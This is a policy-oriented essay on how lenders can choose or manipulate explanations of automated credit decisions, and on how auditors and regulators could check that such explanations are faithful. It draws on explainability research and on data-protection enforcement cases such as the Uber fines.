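A lender can usually get a convenient explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and the recipient of the explanation want different things. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation against the lender. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let the lender influence the explanation: the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data that some methods compare the applicant with.

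Their experiments show how much these choices can change an explanation. On a German credit dataset with 20 factors, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated under one model also worked under another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the same method could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In a constructed example, using the whole population instead of one group as the reference data moved almost all of the importance from one factor to another.

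In the most worrying result, Bordt and colleagues used a breast cancer dataset to train one classifier on the true labels, with 96% accuracy, and the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a reader could not have used them to judge whether the model had learned anything.

People who use these methods for a living know about the problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, and 21 of them had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees mostly looked at which factors came top, so one of the researchers' measures compares the top k factors in two explanations:

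feature agreement = number of factors in both lists ÷ k

In the invented loan case, the delinquency and the inquiries have the two largest Shapley shares. Correcting one factor at a time instead ranks the short history and high utilisation first. The two top-two lists have no factors in common, so their feature agreement at k = 2 is 0, although both come from correct calculations on the same one-line model.

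Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on real datasets. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data than on data about criminal defendants, which had only seven factors. They also tended to disagree at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. Lenders with complex models and hundreds of factors may therefore have the most explanations to choose from.

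In a final study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 academics and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 33% of cases, participants chose an explanation because they preferred its method in general, for instance because its theory was better or its paper more recent. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which tests plausibility. These participants had nothing to gain from either answer. A lender's staff might choose the same way and also prefer the explanation that causes less trouble.

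The lender in the invented case could use this freedom without saying anything false. It might name the short credit history and leave out the card utilisation. The applicant can hardly dispute how long they have had credit, but they might notice that the utilisation figure was wrong.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated black box has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. Their argument is convincing for rankings of factors, since even the one-line model in the invented case allows several. But some explanations are false under any method, such as a letter that cites a factor the model never used, or a counterfactual whose suggested change would still lead to a refusal. An authority could punish those errors without deciding which true explanation is best.

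### Innocent explanations for unfair models

A provider could also deliberately conceal how its model makes decisions. Many explanation methods test the model on artificial applications, often unlike any a real person would send. As Bordt and colleagues explain, a dishonest provider can change how the model treats these applications without changing any real decision. By 2020, researchers had used this weakness to produce innocent-looking explanations for discriminatory models. In a related demonstration, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people with legal training a misleading account of a biased bail model.

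Later research has made the problem look harder to solve. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study on building a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. They also cite a 2023 proof that feature attributions that tell people how to get a different result become easier to manipulate as the model gets more complex.

These were all demonstrations by researchers and don't show that any lender has done the same. An examiner who could read a lender's code might catch some deliberate tricks, but it would be much harder to object to a lender that had tried ten ordinary models of similar accuracy and kept the one with the most convenient explanations.

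### Checking explanations without access to the model

Refused applicants could try to expose false explanations by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much an outsider could learn this way. The auditor in the paper sees a sample of applications, each with its decision and explanation, but cannot submit new applications or look inside the model.

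They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the group of people it covers, and measure its accuracy in two steps:

- local loss = share of people in the group for whom the rule gives the wrong decision
- explainability loss = share of all explanations whose local loss reaches a chosen limit

We can calculate the local loss for three rules that the lender in the invented case might state. The table assumes that all 16 possible combinations of the four problems are equally common.

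| Rule in the letter | Combinations it covers | Refused by the model | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refuse people with a past delinquency and recent inquiries." | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| "We refuse people with a short history and high utilisation." | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| "We refuse people with a short history, high utilisation and a past delinquency." | 2 | 2 | 0% |

All three rules correctly predict this applicant's refusal, so the applicant cannot use their own result to tell the rules apart, though an auditor with enough other cases could. The first rule uses the two factors with the largest Shapley shares, but listing those factors in a notice isn't a claim that they are enough for a refusal. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework does not cover Shapley methods because it is unclear what rule they imply or whom that rule applies to.

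But the auditor needs to see other people in the group that an explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that the narrowest explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 100,000 cases will contain about 100 people to test it on. If it covers one in a million, the pool will probably contain nobody except the person who received it.

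Explanations of complex models can be far narrower than that. In an artificial example with d factors, the researchers prove that for some people, any weighted-sum explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 factors, that maximum is about one person in 1.2 billion. The researchers conclude that groups of users, including those organised by campaigners, cannot verify explanations in such settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

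This conclusion applies to complex models with many factors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of simpler tabular data can be audited, and the invented case would be easy to audit because many applicants would share the same four facts. Some false letters are also easy to expose without statistics, such as one that cites a debt the applicant never had. An explanation that passes the researchers' test could still mislead people in another way, so they call passing necessary but not sufficient for trust.

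*XAudit* (2022) is more optimistic. In its experiments, explanations considerably reduced the number of questions an auditor had to ask a model on average. But the auditor could choose its questions, and the study left approximate or incorrect explanations to future research. It therefore shows that honest explanations can help someone audit a model, but not how to tell whether the explanations are honest.

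### What regulators and courts have penalised

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest recent penalty for automated decisions, over decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds, neither of which was a false explanation. Uber had let computers alone suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which breached Article 22 of the GDPR, and it had not told drivers enough about automated decision-making, which breached Article 13.

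Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate. The company says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Sterling also notes that appeals often reduce or overturn large fines on technology companies.

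An earlier fine was more closely related to the quality of explanations. In December 2023, the authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly. According to The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands*, drivers who wanted to see their data had trouble finding the form, and the information they received was hard to interpret. Uber appealed that fine too.

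Courts have mostly ordered better explanations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide information meeting the standard set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court of Justice imposed no penalty in that case, although the Viennese court had found signs of false information.

| Case | What was wrong | Missing, vague or false? | Result |
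|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, December 2023 | Data was hard to request and to interpret | Vague or hard to obtain | €10 million fine, appealed |
| Austrian credit agency, May 2025 | Information did not meet the legal standard | Missing or inadequate | Order to supply it within four weeks |
| Uber, August 2026 | No human took part, and drivers received too little information | Missing | €825 million fine, appealed |

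Three cases are too few to show that no authority has punished a false explanation, but the pattern is what we would expect if regulators act on what they can prove. They can prove that nobody reviewed a decision, or that drivers couldn't find a form, without working out how a model weighs its factors. They would usually have to test the model to prove that a clear and complete letter is false.

The Uber fine also suggests that the size of penalties is not the main problem. The Dutch authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. A fine that large would deter the lender in the earlier example even if the chance of discovery were about 1 in 8,000, although most lenders have much less turnover than Uber. But if regulators never test whether explanations are true, the chance of discovery may be close to zero, and then even a very large fine would not deter lenders.

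The speed of enforcement also matters. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection regulator CNIL, says that more than 170 drivers brought the complaint through a French human rights group in 2020. The fine came six years later. A company that discounts distant and uncertain penalties would take such a fine less seriously than its size suggests.

### A market in which every firm must explain

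A duty to explain also affects competition between firms. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use a mathematical model to argue that requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. Their market has two firms selling an AI-based product such as a loan. Each chooses its quality q and price p, and a regulator sets the level of explanation ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit from buying is:

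benefit = θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

Here θ is how much the customer cares about quality, |x − e| is the distance between the explanation that would suit the customer best and the one the firm gives, and t is how much that distance bothers customers. A full explanation makes the last term zero because it suits everyone. Each firm's profit is its price multiplied by its market share, minus βq², the cost of quality.

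The harm comes from price competition. If two firms explain their decisions differently, each attracts the customers who prefer its method and can charge them more. When the firms have equal quality and sit at opposite ends of the range, the standard price in such models is t(1 − ξ). If t is €100, each firm charges €50 when ξ is 0.5, €10 when it is 0.9, and nothing when it is 1. At a price of zero, neither firm can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market and nobody can buy the product.

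The paper's title is more negative than its results. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandatory explanations generally make society better off, and that a regulator can avoid the collapse by requiring somewhat less than full explanation. They also find that when customers choose mainly by explanation, unregulated firms that use different methods would withhold some information, even though explanations cost them nothing.

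The collapse is unlikely in consumer lending because several of the model's assumptions fit that market poorly. The model assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, so it leaves out refused applicants, who most need an explanation. It also assumes that people may choose a firm for its style of explanation, but most borrowers probably care more about the interest rate, which would make t small. In the model, full explanations are safe when βt is below 4/9. Falling prices also benefit borrowers until a firm leaves the market.

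The argument is weaker still for firms that use the same explanation method. Mohammadi and colleagues count full explanation as harmful in that case because the model has no stable outcome when βt is above 4/9. But without a stable outcome, the model doesn't predict what would happen, so it is not evidence that customers would lose.

Other assumptions in the model favour a mandate: explanations cost nothing to produce, do not reduce accuracy and do not help customers game the system. Mohammadi and colleagues justify the assumption about accuracy by citing Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. If a mandate raised lenders' costs or made their predictions worse, borrowers might face higher interest rates or more refusals.

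The model contains no false explanations, which is its most important omission for a duty to explain. The level ξ measures how much a firm explains, and customers benefit from all of it. If customers could not tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible, they would value both equally, and a firm that spent money on faithfulness would gain nothing over a rival that did not. The model therefore cannot show whether a mandate would produce true explanations.

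### Designs that could make faithfulness pay

A regulator could make false explanations easier to discover, make them more expensive for the lender, or leave less room for them.

| Design | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| An authority inspects the model | Skilled staff, and a great deal of time for large systems | Cannot settle which of several true explanations the lender should have given |
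| The lender logs decisions so that others can re-run them | Storage, upkeep of old software, and keeping refused applicants' data | The lender controls the log |
| An examiner scores explanations by how well they predict other decisions | Access to the model or to very many decisions | A false rule can predict well, and a very narrow rule always does |
| The letter must state for which other applications it holds | Calculating the limits, and perhaps using a simpler model | The stated range may be tiny or false |
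| The law requires readable models for some uses | Usually a little accuracy, and the work of replacing existing models | The lender still chooses the factors, the data and the reasons it gives |

An inspector has reason to check both the lender's model and the letters that explain its decisions to applicants. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who can submit applications to the model would do better to test it directly for discrimination and other faults than to rely on the lender's explanations, because the lender has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal those faults. Direct testing is a good way to find out whether the model is fair, but applicants act on the letters they receive, and even a fair model can come with letters that lead them to work on the wrong factor.

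Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a system built by a large team might be very difficult or impossible, even with access to the code and training data. Re-running logged decisions would be an easier way to check letters. The lender would store each application, the exact model version and the letter it sent. If a letter said that lower card utilisation would have led to approval, an inspector could lower that figure in the stored application and see whether the model approves it.

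The inspector would need only a small sample. If one letter in ten is false, the chance of finding at least one false letter among 30 chosen at random is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

At that rate, an authority would have to visit slightly more than one lender in ten each year to exceed the 10% chance of discovery in the first example. The lender must not be able to choose the sample or rewrite the log. The lender could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's records with the authority, which would reveal any later change. This would not catch information that was false when recorded, so inspectors would also have to compare some records with applicants' own copies. Logs are harder to use when a lender rents a language model, because the supplier may withdraw the version the lender used and the model's answers can vary.

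Re-running a decision works best as a test when the letter contains a definite claim. A list of principal reasons is harder to test unless the law specifies what the list means, for example that the lender would have approved the applicant without those factors.

Scoring explanations by their predictions avoids some of this vagueness. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's explainability loss is one possible score, and Mayne and colleagues' prediction test for language models uses a similar idea. A regulator could publish each lender's score or fine lenders whose scores exceed a limit, which would give them a direct reason to improve.

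A lender could cheat by making its rules narrower. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out, a rule that covers only the applicant is always right but gives them no information, so the regulator would also have to require a minimum breadth. A harder problem is that a false rule can also predict well, like the race-based imitation in Rudin's rearrest example. A good score therefore shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, but doesn't show that it names the factors the model used.

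Günther and colleagues suggest statements of stability, which are guarantees for similar applications. These would turn a vague letter into a promise people can test. The lender in the invented case could write, "We refuse anyone with a short history, high utilisation and a past delinquency, whatever their recent inquiries." A single approved applicant with those three problems would prove the statement false. The lender could protect itself by promising very little, so a regulator would need to set a minimum range. Wachter and colleagues go further by proposing a contract to approve anyone who makes the stated changes.

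Readable models reduce the problem. Bordt and colleagues argue that if society is unwilling to give the decision-maker any discretion, the only solution is to forbid black boxes for that use. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them when the parties had opposing interests. The lender in the invented case would also still choose which reasons to give. Publishing the model would remove most of that advantage, although some applicants might then learn to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

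Readable models usually lose little accuracy in consumer credit, so it would be reasonable to require a lender that wants to use a black box to show how much accuracy it gains. If the lender keeps the black box, re-runnable logs and random checks seem the best value among the other designs, because they test the letters that people actually receive. A mandate could then use prediction scores and statements of stability for complex models whose letters make broader claims.
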